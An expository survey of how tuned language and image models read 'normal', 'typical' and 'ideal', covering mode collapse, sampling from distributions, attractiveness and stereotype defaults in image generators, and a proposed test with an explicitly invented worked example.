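Zhang and colleagues write the reward as the true quality of an answer plus a weight w times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. (They call the weight α, but it has nothing to do with value bias.) Putting this reward into the tilting formula gives:

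π*(x) ∝ π₀(x)^γ · exp(r_true(x)/β), where γ = 1 + w/β

Any positive w makes γ greater than one, and raising probabilities to a power greater than one makes the large ones larger and the small ones smaller. When many answers are equally good, as with jokes or names for a character, the model favors the more familiar ones. If the preference for familiarity is strong enough, the model gives only the most familiar answer.

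The television example shows how this differs from a preference for healthy answers. The table uses the same base model and sets w equal to β, so γ is 2.

| What raters prefer | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4.20 |
| Less television | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 3.25 |
| Familiar answers | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 4.26 |
| Both | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 3.61 |

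A preference for familiar answers narrows the range of answers but barely changes their mean. When combined with a preference for less television, it weakens the lean towards the ideal, because the base model's most common answer is 4 hours. If the most common answer had been 2 hours, for example because thousands of health pages repeat that as a recommended limit, both preferences would have pushed answers in the same direction.

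Typicality bias concerns wording, whereas the example treats each number as the whole answer. A familiar phrase may not describe what is typical. "Green banana" is a more typical phrase than "yellow banana", although most bananas are yellow when eaten. A reply that begins "The average person watches about" may sound conventional but end with a figure that is ten years out of date. A rater could also mark down a correct average because it is oddly phrased.

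Because the HelpSteer pairs matched on correctness, the study supports a preference for familiar answers only among those that raters consider equally correct. It doesn't show that raters would choose a familiar false answer over an unfamiliar true one. Such ties may be common with "normal", since the average and the recommended amount are both defensible answers. Raters could then prefer the more familiar sentence, whichever sense it expresses.

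### Fewer kinds of answer

Tuned models often give less varied answers than the models they came from. This is usually called **mode collapse**, after the mode, the most common value. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, examined whether this loss of variety extends to how models relate concepts to one another. They compared five pairs of models, with only one model in each pair having had preference tuning. In most pairs, the model without preference tuning was already instruction-tuned, which helps isolate the effect of preferences.

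In one task, each model played 150 different people. As each person, it named the colour it most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation", and did so twice. If a population holds different ideas, two people's answers should differ more than one person's two answers do. Human participants scored 15.82 on a measure based on that comparison, and none of the models came close. Preference tuning lowered the models' scores by 0.495 on average, which is small compared with the human score, but the models' scores were already low before tuning.

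In the other task, people and models answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The researchers used the answers to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of the same thing. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models fell well below these figures, and few showed the extra disagreement over politicians. Preference tuning lowered the probability by another 0.079.

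The pair based on Google's Gemma didn't follow the pattern consistently, and two of the five pairs couldn't be compared in the colour task because one model in each gave too many invalid answers. All the models were small, with 7 billion parameters. Human typicality bias can't be the direct cause in four of the five tuned models, because they learned from the preferences of other AI models. Those other models may have picked up the same bias toward familiar text from their own training.

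Asking a model to play different people added little variety to its answers. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) reports that adding unrelated or scrambled text to the prompt increased variety more than describing a person's age, job and home town. But random text may vary the answers without making them resemble those of any real group.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training makes a model's output less varied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites evidence that instruction tuning preserves variety and preference tuning reduces it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites other work in which the stage that reduced variety most differed between model families. It also reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match, so a loss of variety isn't inevitable.

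Sometimes a model's default comes simply from what its tuning data contain. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data used after pretraining. A default for "a typical family" could arise in the same way, without anyone preferring it, from a few thousand examples that happened to describe similar families.

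### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A tuned model that always gives the same answer may still be able to report how answers vary. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026), Jang, Kim and Lee asked GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. In 200 separate requests, it chose A every time. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of requests. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 about half the time.

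They measured such errors by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the results to match the target. Always choosing A when the target is 70% gives a distance of 0.30. Across five targets, the average distance was higher after tuning in all three families for which they had a base model:

| Model family | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
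| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models weren't reliable either, but tuning made them worse. According to its public description, the Mistral model had no reinforcement learning from human feedback, so this failure can occur without human raters. OLMo-2's developers released a model from every stage of training. The distance rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after instruction tuning, 0.41 after preference tuning and 0.44 after a final round of reinforcement learning.

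Jang and colleagues also checked whether any further training would have the same effect. A version of Qwen2.5 that had extensive further training for programming, on text other than instructions, sampled about as well as its base model. They then varied the size of the change that instruction tuning makes to a model's weights. The errors were smaller when they applied only part of the change and larger when they exaggerated it. These results are fairly strong evidence that instruction tuning causes the problem, at least in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

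The model did much better when the researchers had it describe the distribution in one reply, either as a list of examples or as a set of probabilities. The average distance was then 0.03, compared with at least 0.43 for every method in which they asked for one answer at a time. The prompt had already stated the target, so the model only had to repeat it in another form, which makes this part of the result less impressive.

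Their test on opinion surveys is harder because the model had to supply the distribution itself. They took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different Americans, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. In a smaller check with 50 repeats, 57% of the combinations of person and question produced the same answer every time. The distance between the pooled answers and the real results was 0.46. It fell to 0.22 when they asked the model, in a single request, what percentage of Americans would choose each answer.

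Matching the imaginary respondents to Pew's real ones didn't help, so the choice of respondents wasn't the problem. Describing was more accurate even on the 25 questions the model described worst, with a distance of 0.34 compared with 0.49 for answering as individuals, so its advantage wasn't limited to questions where the model had good information. Plečko and colleagues found a similar pattern, with scores of 22 for questions about a person and 41 for questions about a probability. Still, a distance of 0.22 means more than a fifth of the answers were in the wrong place.

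*Verbalized Sampling* applies the same difference to prompting. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. In creative writing, this made the results 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from a direct request, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety.

More variety doesn't make the stated probabilities accurate. In an example from the paper, a model asked in this way to name a US state gives Alaska a probability of 0.17 and Maine 0.15. An even draw from the 50 states would give each 0.02, and each state's share of the US population is smaller still.

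Someone who asks a chatbot for "a typical person" may want one person or a representative group. A novelist who needs one ordinary office worker loses little if the model would describe the same worker to everyone else, and could even argue that a typical worker should be the same each time. A market researcher who makes the request a hundred times to simulate a hundred customers gets nearly the same customer each time. The researcher would get a better spread by asking the model once for the percentage of each type of customer, then drawing the hundred customers with an ordinary random number generator.

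Even the novelist's worker may be unusual, because few people are typical in every respect. Suppose a model gives him the most common value for each of five characteristics, such as age group, commute and lunch, and each value is true of 70% of office workers. If the characteristics are unrelated, only about 17% of workers (0.7⁵) have all five.

Collapse can also exaggerate a lean towards the ideal. In the television example, tuning left a probability of 0.47 on 2 hours and 0.53 on 4 or 6 hours together. A model that sampled from these probabilities would give the ideal, 2 hours, a little less than half the time. A model that always gave its most probable answer would say that a typical person watches 2 hours, and never 4 or 6. Asking for the whole distribution should bring those answers back, but it may not remove the lean. Jang and colleagues measured the total variation distance between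 the model's descriptions and the survey results, which doesn't show whether the errors favoured the answers that people approve of.

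## What image models draw for a normal, typical or ideal person

When a user asks an image generator for a typical nurse, it has to choose the nurse's sex, age, build, skin colour and dress, and it can't add a caveat as a chatbot can. The user may not notice these choices, because a picture of one nurse doesn't look like a claim about nurses in general.

### Four pictures of a typical nurse

The request "a typical nurse" has at least four reasonable readings. Suppose, for illustration, that nine nurses in ten are women.

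| Reading | What 20 pictures would show |
|---|---|
| The most common case | 20 women, all of about the most common age and build |
| A random draw from the population | About 18 women and 2 men, of many ages and builds |
| The culture's stereotype | 20 women in white caps, which few nurses still wear |
| An attractive version | 20 nurses with clear skin, shiny hair and good teeth |

A picture of the most common kind of nurse and a picture of a nurse chosen at random are both descriptive. A single picture of a middle-aged woman could be either, so only a set of pictures can distinguish them. A picture that makes the nurse attractive is normative. A stereotype fits neither sense well because it shows what people believe about nurses, but an illustrator might want one so that readers recognise a nurse at a glance.

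Some users expect image models to show something like a random sample of real people. In the interviews for *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), participants looked at sets of 50 pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model. Two were surprised at how alike the 50 people in a set looked, since 50 real people would differ. A participant from Egypt got stereotypical pictures full of sand and pyramids.

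### Prompts that say "normal", "perfect" or "beautiful"

Few tests use the word "normal", "typical" or "ideal" in the prompt. In 2024 reporters at The Washington Post asked three image generators for "a full length portrait photo of a normal woman". According to the online magazine The Persistent, all the women in the pictures were thin and 98% had light skin, but 40% had wrinkles and grey hair.

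The thinness is badly wrong as a description of American women, because most American adults are overweight or obese. It fits the official definition of "normal weight" much better, but health can't explain the light skin. The wrinkles and grey hair suggest that the word "normal" may have led the generators to draw older faces than they usually do. But these are second-hand figures from a newspaper's test, and measuring the effect of the word would require a matching set of pictures for the prompt "a woman".

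My Modern Met's *AI's Version of the "Perfect" Person Is an Eye-Opening Look* describes how an eating disorder awareness group asked three image generators for the "perfect" female body "according to social media in 2023". The group judged 40% of its pictures of men and women unrealistic. The words "according to social media" make the prompt a descriptive question about other people's ideal, so an unrealistic body might be an accurate answer.

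*Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) showed participants a set of light-skinned, feminine faces with Western features for "a beautiful person", and then a more diverse set. One participant said the first set matched their own idea of beauty, and another was disappointed to see no men. Many participants valued diversity but described the familiar stereotype as what they expected to see. Users' expectations of a generator may therefore be a poor guide to what they would like it to draw.

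*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of words about looks. It used 1,496 prompts, such as "a charming man" and "a woman with narrow lips", to generate 5,984 pictures with two open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite. Sixty women and non-binary people in Britain rated 1,200 of the pictures. The raters placed 86.5% of the people pictured in the three lightest of six skin types and 74% between the ages of 18 and 34. The people pictured have much lighter skin than the world's population, though perhaps not than Britain's, which is mostly white. They are also much younger than either population.

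Dinkar and colleagues also expected the models to often fail to draw traits that people consider ugly. Some pictures fit this expectation, such as women with full lips when the prompt described narrow lips, but the ratings didn't support it overall. Pictures of women from prompts with "negative" traits were rated as matching their prompts best.

Users can also bring in an ideal without noticing. Many guides recommend a "negative prompt", a list of things the generator should avoid, and these lists often include "ugly" next to faults such as extra limbs. A user who pastes in such a list and asks for a typical man is excluding typical men who would be considered ugly.

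### Attractive people by default

Most of the evidence comes from prompts that don't contain "normal", "typical" or "ideal", even when a headline uses one of those words. The University of Toronto's *New KPE study investigates the ideal body, according to AI* reports on a study whose basic prompts didn't contain "ideal". They asked for "a full-body portrait photo image of a female", or of a male, according to University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes*. The 120 pictures included no woman over 40, no bald man and nobody with a visible disability. More than 90% showed neat, shiny hair, clear skin and symmetrical faces. A random sample of Canada's population would almost certainly have included some women over 40. "Ideal" is the researchers' interpretation of the pictures, and a fair one.

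In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested on a much larger scale whether image generators draw people as more attractive than real people. They gave 27 generators prompts that named some or all of a nationality or ethnic group, a sex and an occupation, but never mentioned looks. Then 550 American adults rated a sample of the generated faces, along with photographs of real people, for attractiveness from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10, and the faces from all 23 generators with enough rated pictures averaged 0.34 to 2.06 points higher. Lighting and polish may explain part of the gap, since the photographs came from research collections.

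Newer releases have not clearly reduced the gap. Between versions of Midjourney, it shrank when measured by software that predicts attractiveness, but grew in human ratings, from 0.97 points for version 6 to 1.62 for version 8. OpenAI's gap fell only slightly, from 2.06 to 1.81. The software's scores agreed only moderately with the human ratings, which Alvero and colleagues trust more for claims about what people find attractive.

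The software allowed a comparison with professional fashion models. If ordinary photographs stand for the average and fashion models for the ideal, the generated faces lie about 60% of the way from the average to the ideal on both of the main automated measures. This is a rough estimate (α̂) of how far the faces lean toward the ideal, because it adds together differences measured in slightly different units. Fashion models are also an imperfect stand-in for the ideal, since few people would want every nurse to look like one.

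The lean was smaller for some groups. On both main measures, every generator's White faces scored above its Black and Nigerian ones. Bias in the software explains only part of this, since the gap between White and Black faces was larger in generated pictures (0.61 standard deviations) than in photographs (0.23) on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance as primary.

Psychologists have long known that blending photographs of many faces produces a face more attractive than most of the originals. An image generator that reproduces common features might therefore draw attractive people even if it follows the descriptive sense of "normal" or "typical" and has no preference for beauty.

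Raters' preferences also play a part. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports a study in which 47 people ranked sets of four faces. They were told that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs of celebrities. Comparing only the real photographs removes differences in how well a model drew the face. People still ranked the faces they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge only image quality. The effect was larger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

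Reward models trained on such rankings had the same bias. In four of the five the researchers tested, the score was more closely related to attractiveness than to any of the other 39 facial attributes. The exception, ImageReward, was trained on ratings from people whose instructions stressed accuracy to the prompt, image quality and harmlessness. When Mannering and colleagues tuned two image models with other reward models, the faces became more attractive, younger and more often female.

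They then tried "a photo of an unattractive face", using a method that raises each picture's reward by adjusting the random noise it starts from, without changing the image model. After 20 adjustments, the average predicted attractiveness of the pictures from one model, PixArt-α, had risen from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt asked for an unattractive face. The averaging effect can't explain this result, though it may explain some of the attractiveness present before any tuning.

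Attractive pictures can also change how people judge real faces. Alvero and colleagues had 570 adults assess job applicants. Participants who saw only real faces advanced 77.4% of the candidates to an interview. Those who also saw eight profiles with AI-generated faces advanced 72.5% of the real candidates. The researchers had picked AI faces that raters found especially attractive, so ordinary output would probably have a smaller effect.

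### Stereotyped defaults

Studies of early image generators found that many pictures matched a stereotype more closely than they matched any real population. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, compared pictures of household things, such as front doors and kitchens, with pictures from prompts that also named a continent. When the prompt named no location, the doors and kitchens looked most like the North American ones, although most of the world's doors and kitchens are elsewhere. An American user might have wanted an American door, but the prompt contained no information about the user.

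In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington found that Stable Diffusion almost never drew Indigenous people, even when asked for a person from Australia. About 4% of Australians are Indigenous, so a model that picked Australians at random would draw an Indigenous person about once in 25 pictures. A model that always drew the most common case would leave out Indigenous people and every other minority, even if its idea of the majority were accurate.

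*ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) found that adding "rich" or "poor" to a prompt didn't always change the pictures much. Pictures of "a Bangladeshi person" looked much like those of both "a poor Bangladeshi person" and "a rich Bangladeshi person", while pictures of "a Swiss person" were quite distinct from those of either a rich or poor Swiss person.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in a wider range of scenes. A **stereotyped default** is a stereotyped attribute that an image model draws when the prompt doesn't mention that attribute. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2026) uses the similar term "default images" differently, for the near-identical pictures that Midjourney produces from words it doesn't recognize. Dai and colleagues started with pairs of sentences that people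 had written to test language models for stereotypes, and used a language model to turn each pair into three prompts for the same scene. In one set, the prompts describe a person, a Black person and a White person sprinting on a track.

The researchers generated three pictures for each prompt with Qwen-Image, an open model. From 4,705 sets of prompts, they kept the 1,831 in which the pictures for the neutral prompt leaned towards the stereotype. Two AI judges labelled each picture by the attribute it showed. One judge labelled 52.5% of the pictures for neutral prompts as showing the stereotype and 5.4% as showing the opposite. The other used the label "neither" more often, and its figures were 37.0% and 3.5%. These rates would be lower for prompts chosen at random, because the researchers selected scenes that had a default. Before the selection, about a third of the sets leaned towards the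 stereotype.

Explicit requests also worked better when they agreed with the stereotype:

| Neutral pictures that showed the stereotype | Success when asked for the stereotype | Success when asked for the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | About 38% | About 38% |
| One or two | 80.9% | About 53% |
| All three | 97.3% | About 54% |

Among scenes with some default, a stronger default widened the gap by making the stereotype easier to get, not by making the opposite harder to get. The failures on opposite requests did change, though. When all three neutral pictures showed the stereotype, 31.0% of the pictures for the opposite request showed it too, compared with 2.8% when none of the neutral pictures did. Qwen-Image, for example, drew a man every time the researchers asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation".

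The visibility of the attributes may explain part of the pattern. Gender is easy to see in a picture, unlike kindness, so scenes with visible attributes will tend to have both a measurable default and more successful requests. But visibility should help requests for the opposite of the default as much as requests that match it. The success rate rose to 97.3% for matching requests and stayed flat for opposite ones, which suggests that the default made the opposite requests less likely to succeed.

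Commercial models have similar defaults. On a 0-to-5 scale of how strongly a picture shows the stereotype, pictures from neutral prompts scored 3.49 for OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and 3.16 for Google's Nano Banana 2, compared with 3.39 for Qwen-Image. All four models that Dai and colleagues tested drew a white couple for an outdoor wedding. The researchers didn't test whether the two commercial models follow requests for the opposite, but GPT Image 2 may well do better, since its pictures matched the neutral prompts 99.6% of the time.

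IMPLICIT-Bench can't distinguish a stereotype from the most common case. Most movers are probably men, so a man is a defensible picture of "a mover", but no reading of "typical" justifies drawing a man for "a woman mover".

In *Exploring Normativity in Stable Diffusion*, Dutoit and Caramiaux (2026) asked 14 designers, illustrators and other visual artists who were new to image generators to illustrate a recording of a hike and a news story. The story was about a man in his forties who visited every US national park with his grandmother, who is in her nineties. The artists noticed that the model often left the man out or made him as old as his grandmother, and that it kept repeating layouts and camera angles. When they gave fewer details, it gave the grandmother white hair, glasses and a cane.

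Several participants gave up part of their idea. Some asked for a conventional family portrait, and others dropped their concept and worked with whatever the model had drawn first. One said, "I assisted the tool, but I don't know if the tool needed it." The group was small and had little practice with prompts, and experienced users might have got the grandson they wanted. Still, researchers who only count what pictures show would miss these compromises, because a finished picture doesn't show what its maker originally wanted.

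### Even mixes and real proportions

The usual remedy is to make the people in the pictures more varied, often by adding words such as "female" or "Latino" to the prompt before it reaches the image model. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, reviewed this research and found that studies mainly aim either for an equal share of each group or for a mix that matches real statistics, such as the share of women in an occupation. Few of the studies set a rule for how close the mix must come to its target, and some adopted equal shares without a good justification.

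Critics of the equal target can object that it is a normative answer to a descriptive question. If nine in ten nurses are women, someone who asks what typical nurses look like and gets ten men and ten women will overestimate the share of men fivefold. The mistake is more obvious in historical images. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it drew Black and Asian men and women as German soldiers from 1943.

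This is a good objection to equal shares when the question is about frequency, but it doesn't justify leaving the models alone. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of US workforce figures. They also cite a study in which women made up about 10% of the engineers a model drew, compared with 25% in its training pictures. A model that always drew the most common case would have drawn no women, and one that sampled at random from the training pictures would have drawn 25%, so this model was somewhere between the two. Language models show a similar narrowing when they sample one answer at a time.

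Smith and colleagues also cite evidence that pictures change what people believe about a group's real make-up. This evidence counts against skewed pictures, but also against an even mix if viewers take it as a description of the real group.

Many requests aren't about frequency. A designer who asks for "a nurse" for a recruitment leaflet may prefer an even mix of men and women, regardless of what share of nurses are men, because the leaflet should appeal to everyone. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* objects that 20 pictures of "a successful person" showed young white men in business dress, when the set as a whole should have been diverse. There are no official statistics on who counts as successful, so a descriptive target would be hard to set.

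Matching real population proportions can also be the wrong goal. *Ensuring Appropriate Representation in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Medical Imagery* gave DALL-E 3 a hidden instruction meant to make its pictures of the skin disease psoriasis reflect the US population. Those proportions suit a set of pictures showing American patients as a group, but a medical student also has to recognise psoriasis on dark skin and would learn more from a set with a larger share of pictures of dark skin.

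Image generators differ in the gender mix they produce. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, men made up 86.5% of the hospital executives drawn by DALL-E, 69.5% of those drawn by Midjourney and 50.3% of those drawn by Google's Imagen. Imagen's even split could come from a deliberate correction or from different training images, and a user who sees only the pictures cannot tell which.

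Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, describe a system that lets users choose what share of the pictures should show each group. Users can choose equal shares, real figures for a country or the world, or their own mix. For real figures, a language model looks up the statistics and reports its sources and a confidence estimate. The system then writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the pictures among the groups in the chosen proportions. In tests with 36 prompts, the skin tones in the pictures shifted toward the chosen proportions.

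The system can't guarantee that its images match real figures, because official statistics count race or ethnicity, while the researchers measured skin tone. When it finds no reliable statistics, as for "a smiling person", it uses equal shares of six skin types unless the user sets another target. A user who had asked for real figures would then get a normative answer, although the system records which target it used.

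Choosing a target also helps less when the user wants only one picture, because one picture of a nurse can't match a target of 90% female. The system could choose the nurse's gender at random in the target proportions, which would be fair over thousands of requests but might give this user a nurse they didn't have in mind. If pictures are slow or expensive to make, it may be better to ask the user first.

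## How to test whether a model picks the intended sense

Suppose a model gives 175 pounds as the weight of a normal American man who is 5 feet 9 inches tall. The average American man is about that tall and weighs 199 pounds, so the answer is 24 pounds too low if "normal" means average. The model's estimate of the average may be wrong, or its estimate may be good and it may have interpreted "normal" partly as "healthy". Telling these explanations apart takes several more questions.

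### Choosing the quantities and the questions

A good test uses quantities whose measured average is far from a published or widely shared ideal. Television viewing time, the usual example, is a poor choice because the measured average is only 16 minutes a day above the ideal in Bear and Knobe's survey, so an answer of two and a half hours would fit either sense. Weight works better because even the upper end of the official healthy range is 30 pounds below the average man's weight.

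The list also needs quantities whose ideal is above the average, such as servings of vegetables, to catch a model that answers every question with the same small number.

The tester asks 12 questions about each quantity. The first four differ only in whether they use "average", "normal", "typical" or "ideal". Each question goes into a separate conversation, as in the experiments by Sivaprasad and colleagues. The next four repeat these questions after a context that calls for a description, such as an engineer working out the load on aircraft seats. The last four repeat them after a context that calls for a recommendation, such as a man choosing a target weight.

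The "average" and "ideal" questions serve as controls, because the context shouldn't change their answers much. If the model gives a higher average when the question mentions a man who wants to lose weight, the context has probably changed which population the model is describing, and that might also explain a change in its answer about "normal".

### One item worked through

The answers below are invented. They come from two imaginary models and are in pounds.

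| Question about an American man of 5 feet 9 inches | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 176 | 198 |
| Ideal weight | 160 | 160 |
| Typical weight, no context | 176 | 194 |
| Normal weight, no context | 175 | 175 |
| Normal weight, for the seat engineer | 176 | 197 |
| Normal weight, for the man choosing a target | 161 | 161 |

The test needs to ask for the average as well as the "normal" figure, because comparing only the "normal" answer with the measured average would find the same error of 24 pounds in both models. Model A also gives 176 when asked for the average, so it has read "normal" descriptively but has the wrong figure for the average. Model B gives almost exactly the right average, and its "normal" answer of 175 is off because it leans towards the ideal. A user who adds "I mean the average" will get a much better answer from Model B and no improvement from Model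 A.

These are different faults, so they need separate scores. The accuracy score is the model's average minus the measured average, which is −23 pounds for Model A and −1 pound for Model B. The score for choosing the sense uses value bias (α̂), calculated from the model's own average and ideal. Value bias should be close to 0 for the engineer and close to 1 for the man choosing a target. The score is the second value minus the first, which is 0.94 for Model A and 0.95 for Model B, so both respond to the context almost perfectly. A model that ignored the context would score 0, whichever sense it always used.

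With no context, neither sense is correct, and α̂ describes only the model's default reading. α̂ is 0.06 for Model A and 0.61 for Model B.

A small lean toward the ideal is hard to interpret, because the model may have taken "normal" to mean the median. The median body mass index of American men corresponds to about 190 pounds at this height, and with Model B's average and ideal, that answer would give an α̂ of 0.21. Asking for the median as well would catch this. α̂ also depends on the gap between a model's average and ideal. An answer five pounds lower raises α̂ by 0.31 for Model A but by only 0.13 for Model B, which has a wider gap.

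Asking for the average shows that Model A's figure is wrong, but not why. Its training text may have contained old surveys, or its estimates of averages may be biased towards the ideal. Testing a long list of quantities, rather than weight alone, might show which. Out-of-date or careless figures should be sometimes too high and sometimes too low for good and bad habits alike, whereas a bias towards the ideal would make the averages too low for bad habits and too high for good ones.

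*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) made a similar comparison with factual questions. It gave five models questions in a clear version and in a vague version that left out the thing they referred to. In 469 cases a model answered both versions. In 97 of these it was right only on the clear version, so it had the knowledge but lacked the information about what was being asked. In another 20 it was right only on the vague version, which shows that some answers change by luck. If luck works equally in both directions, it explains about 20 of the 97.

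In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) instead started with vague questions and had a model rewrite them more clearly. GPT-4o's score on one benchmark rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. The rewriting model had seen the expected answers, so the gain is an upper limit. The question in the title shows how a different reading can be scored as a lack of knowledge. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which has played in the Championship, the English second division, but the benchmark's answer was Manchester City.

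### Checking the contexts with people

A tester may think that a context clearly calls for one sense when other people disagree. One way to check is to ask several people, as Gehring and Roth (2025) did in *AmbiStory*. They collected short stories containing a word with two meanings. In one story, a couple running out of fruit "went out for a date". The couple choose a restaurant in one ending and go to a supermarket in another. At least five people rated how plausible a given meaning was, from 1 to 5, with each ending and without an ending.

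The writers had tried to make one meaning more plausible, but switching the ending changed a meaning's rating by only 1.18 points on average, and some endings made almost no difference. Agreement between raters was 0.506 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Islam and Erana (2026) used the same data in *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 5* and found that in 17–18% of cases one rater called a meaning impossible and another called it the only plausible one.

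"Normal" will probably be harder, because its senses are more closely related than a fruit and a dinner. Gehring and Roth found that most people gave both meanings the top rating when the two were related, as with "drooling" for dribbling and being envious. It would be better to ask people what the speaker wants to know, with the choices "what most men weigh", "what a healthy man weighs", "both" and "can't tell". A model's score for choosing the sense should include only contexts on which most people agree.

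People should also answer the number questions, with a separate group for each wording. Their answers can show whether a model's default differs from most people's, but not which default is correct. If half the people give the average and half the ideal, the tester should report that split and not just the mean.

Human disagreement also limits how well a model can do. Gehring and Roth compared each rater with the others and got a correlation of 0.834, against 0.756 for GPT-4o. Islam and Erana later reached 0.85 by averaging the ratings of ten models, while the best single model reached 0.78. An average of many ratings is steadier than one person's rating, which gives it an advantage in predicting another average, so the higher score doesn't mean that the ten models understood the stories better than people did.

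### How often requests are underspecified

Estimates of how many requests are underspecified range from about 2% to more than 75%, depending on what researchers count. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o label 3,580 queries from five collections used to test language models, allowing several labels per query.

| Label | Example | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|
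| Open-ended | A request to summarise recent work on mRNA | 76.17% |
| Closed-ended | What is the capital of France? | 27.46% |
| Subjective | Who was the greatest philosopher of the 20th century? | 18.69% |
| Incomplete | What is the best team in the league? | 18.27% |
| Ambiguous | What is a transformer? | 1.87% |

The labels are rough. GPT-4o must have labeled some queries both open-ended and closed-ended, which are meant to be opposites, because the two shares add up to more than 100%. When three models labeled whether each query needed more context, all three labeled 1,881 queries (53%) as needing it.

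*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) used a model to label 500 queries from real ChatGPT conversations and counted more than 75% as underspecified. Huang and colleagues used a classifier on four sets of factual questions and found that 16% to 53% of each set was underspecified. The classifier was right about 74% of the time on questions that already had labels.

None of these figures estimates how often people use "normal" without making clear whether they mean typical or ideal. GPT-4o could reasonably label "What is a normal amount of sleep?" ambiguous, incomplete or closed-ended, so the 1.87% figure is weak evidence that the problem is rare.

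### Judging the same reply in different contexts

Malaviya and colleagues also tested whether context, supplied as follow-up questions with answers, changes which reply people prefer. The context for "Is coffee good for you?" might be that the user has high blood pressure. People and models compared pairs of replies. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, and the rest were ties.

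| Replies and judgements | People: GPT-4o | People: Gemini 1.5 Flash | Model judges: GPT-4o | Model judges: Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context for either | 40.24 | 48.78 | 39.07 | 53.00 |
| Context for the judges only | 40.86 | 50.54 | 53.69 | 46.04 |
| Context for both | 52.75 | 32.97 | 68.05 | 31.79 |

When only the judges saw the context, the model judges switched their preference to GPT-4o, but the human judges still preferred Gemini. The human judges switched only when GPT-4o and Gemini had also seen the context before replying. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that model judges check mechanically whether a reply meets each stated condition. The human figures come from about 100 queries per row, so small differences are weak evidence.

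Context also made judges agree more. Agreement rose by about 3 to 11 percentage points among model judges and by about 3 to 9 points among human judges. The rise among human judges was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs of models, and only when the replies had also used the context.

The arrangement in the middle row could show which reading a model defaults to when it answers in ordinary prose, where there may be no single number to score. A model would answer "What is a normal amount of drinking?" with no context. Judges would rate that reply twice, once for a user who wants to compare themselves with other people and once for a user who is worried about their health. If the reply served only the worried user, the model's default would be normative.

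Malaviya and colleagues did something similar for users' backgrounds and found that GPT-4o's default replies seemed to suit Western and better-off users best. But a model gave those ratings, which correlated with people's ratings at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income, with 25 queries for each.

Using a model as the judge is riskier still when the question is about the sense of "normal". If the judge defaults to the normative sense, it may accept a recommended limit as an answer to a question about frequency. The tester can reduce this risk by asking the judge narrower questions, such as whether the reply states how common something is and which figure it calls normal. People should also check a sample of the judge's answers. Asking the model under test for a single number removes the need for a judge, but it prevents the model from giving both the typical and the recommended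 figure, as it might in an ordinary conversation.

### The nearest public benchmark

No public benchmark appears to test whether models take "normal", "typical" and "ideal" descriptively or normatively. The closest is in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026), which uses 697 scenarios about hiring, housing, criminal justice and other decisions. Each scenario has two people with identical qualifications but different demographics, such as a white man and a Black working-class woman. The researchers asked six models what was likely to happen to the two people and what should happen.

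The score is the share of "should" questions on which a model treats both people equally, minus the same share for "likely" questions. A model that predicts discrimination but doesn't practise it scores high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.55 and GPT-5.5 scored −0.14. GPT-5.5 predicted equal treatment almost every time. Its score was below zero because some "should" questions included an instruction to pick one person. Without that instruction, its score was 0.02.

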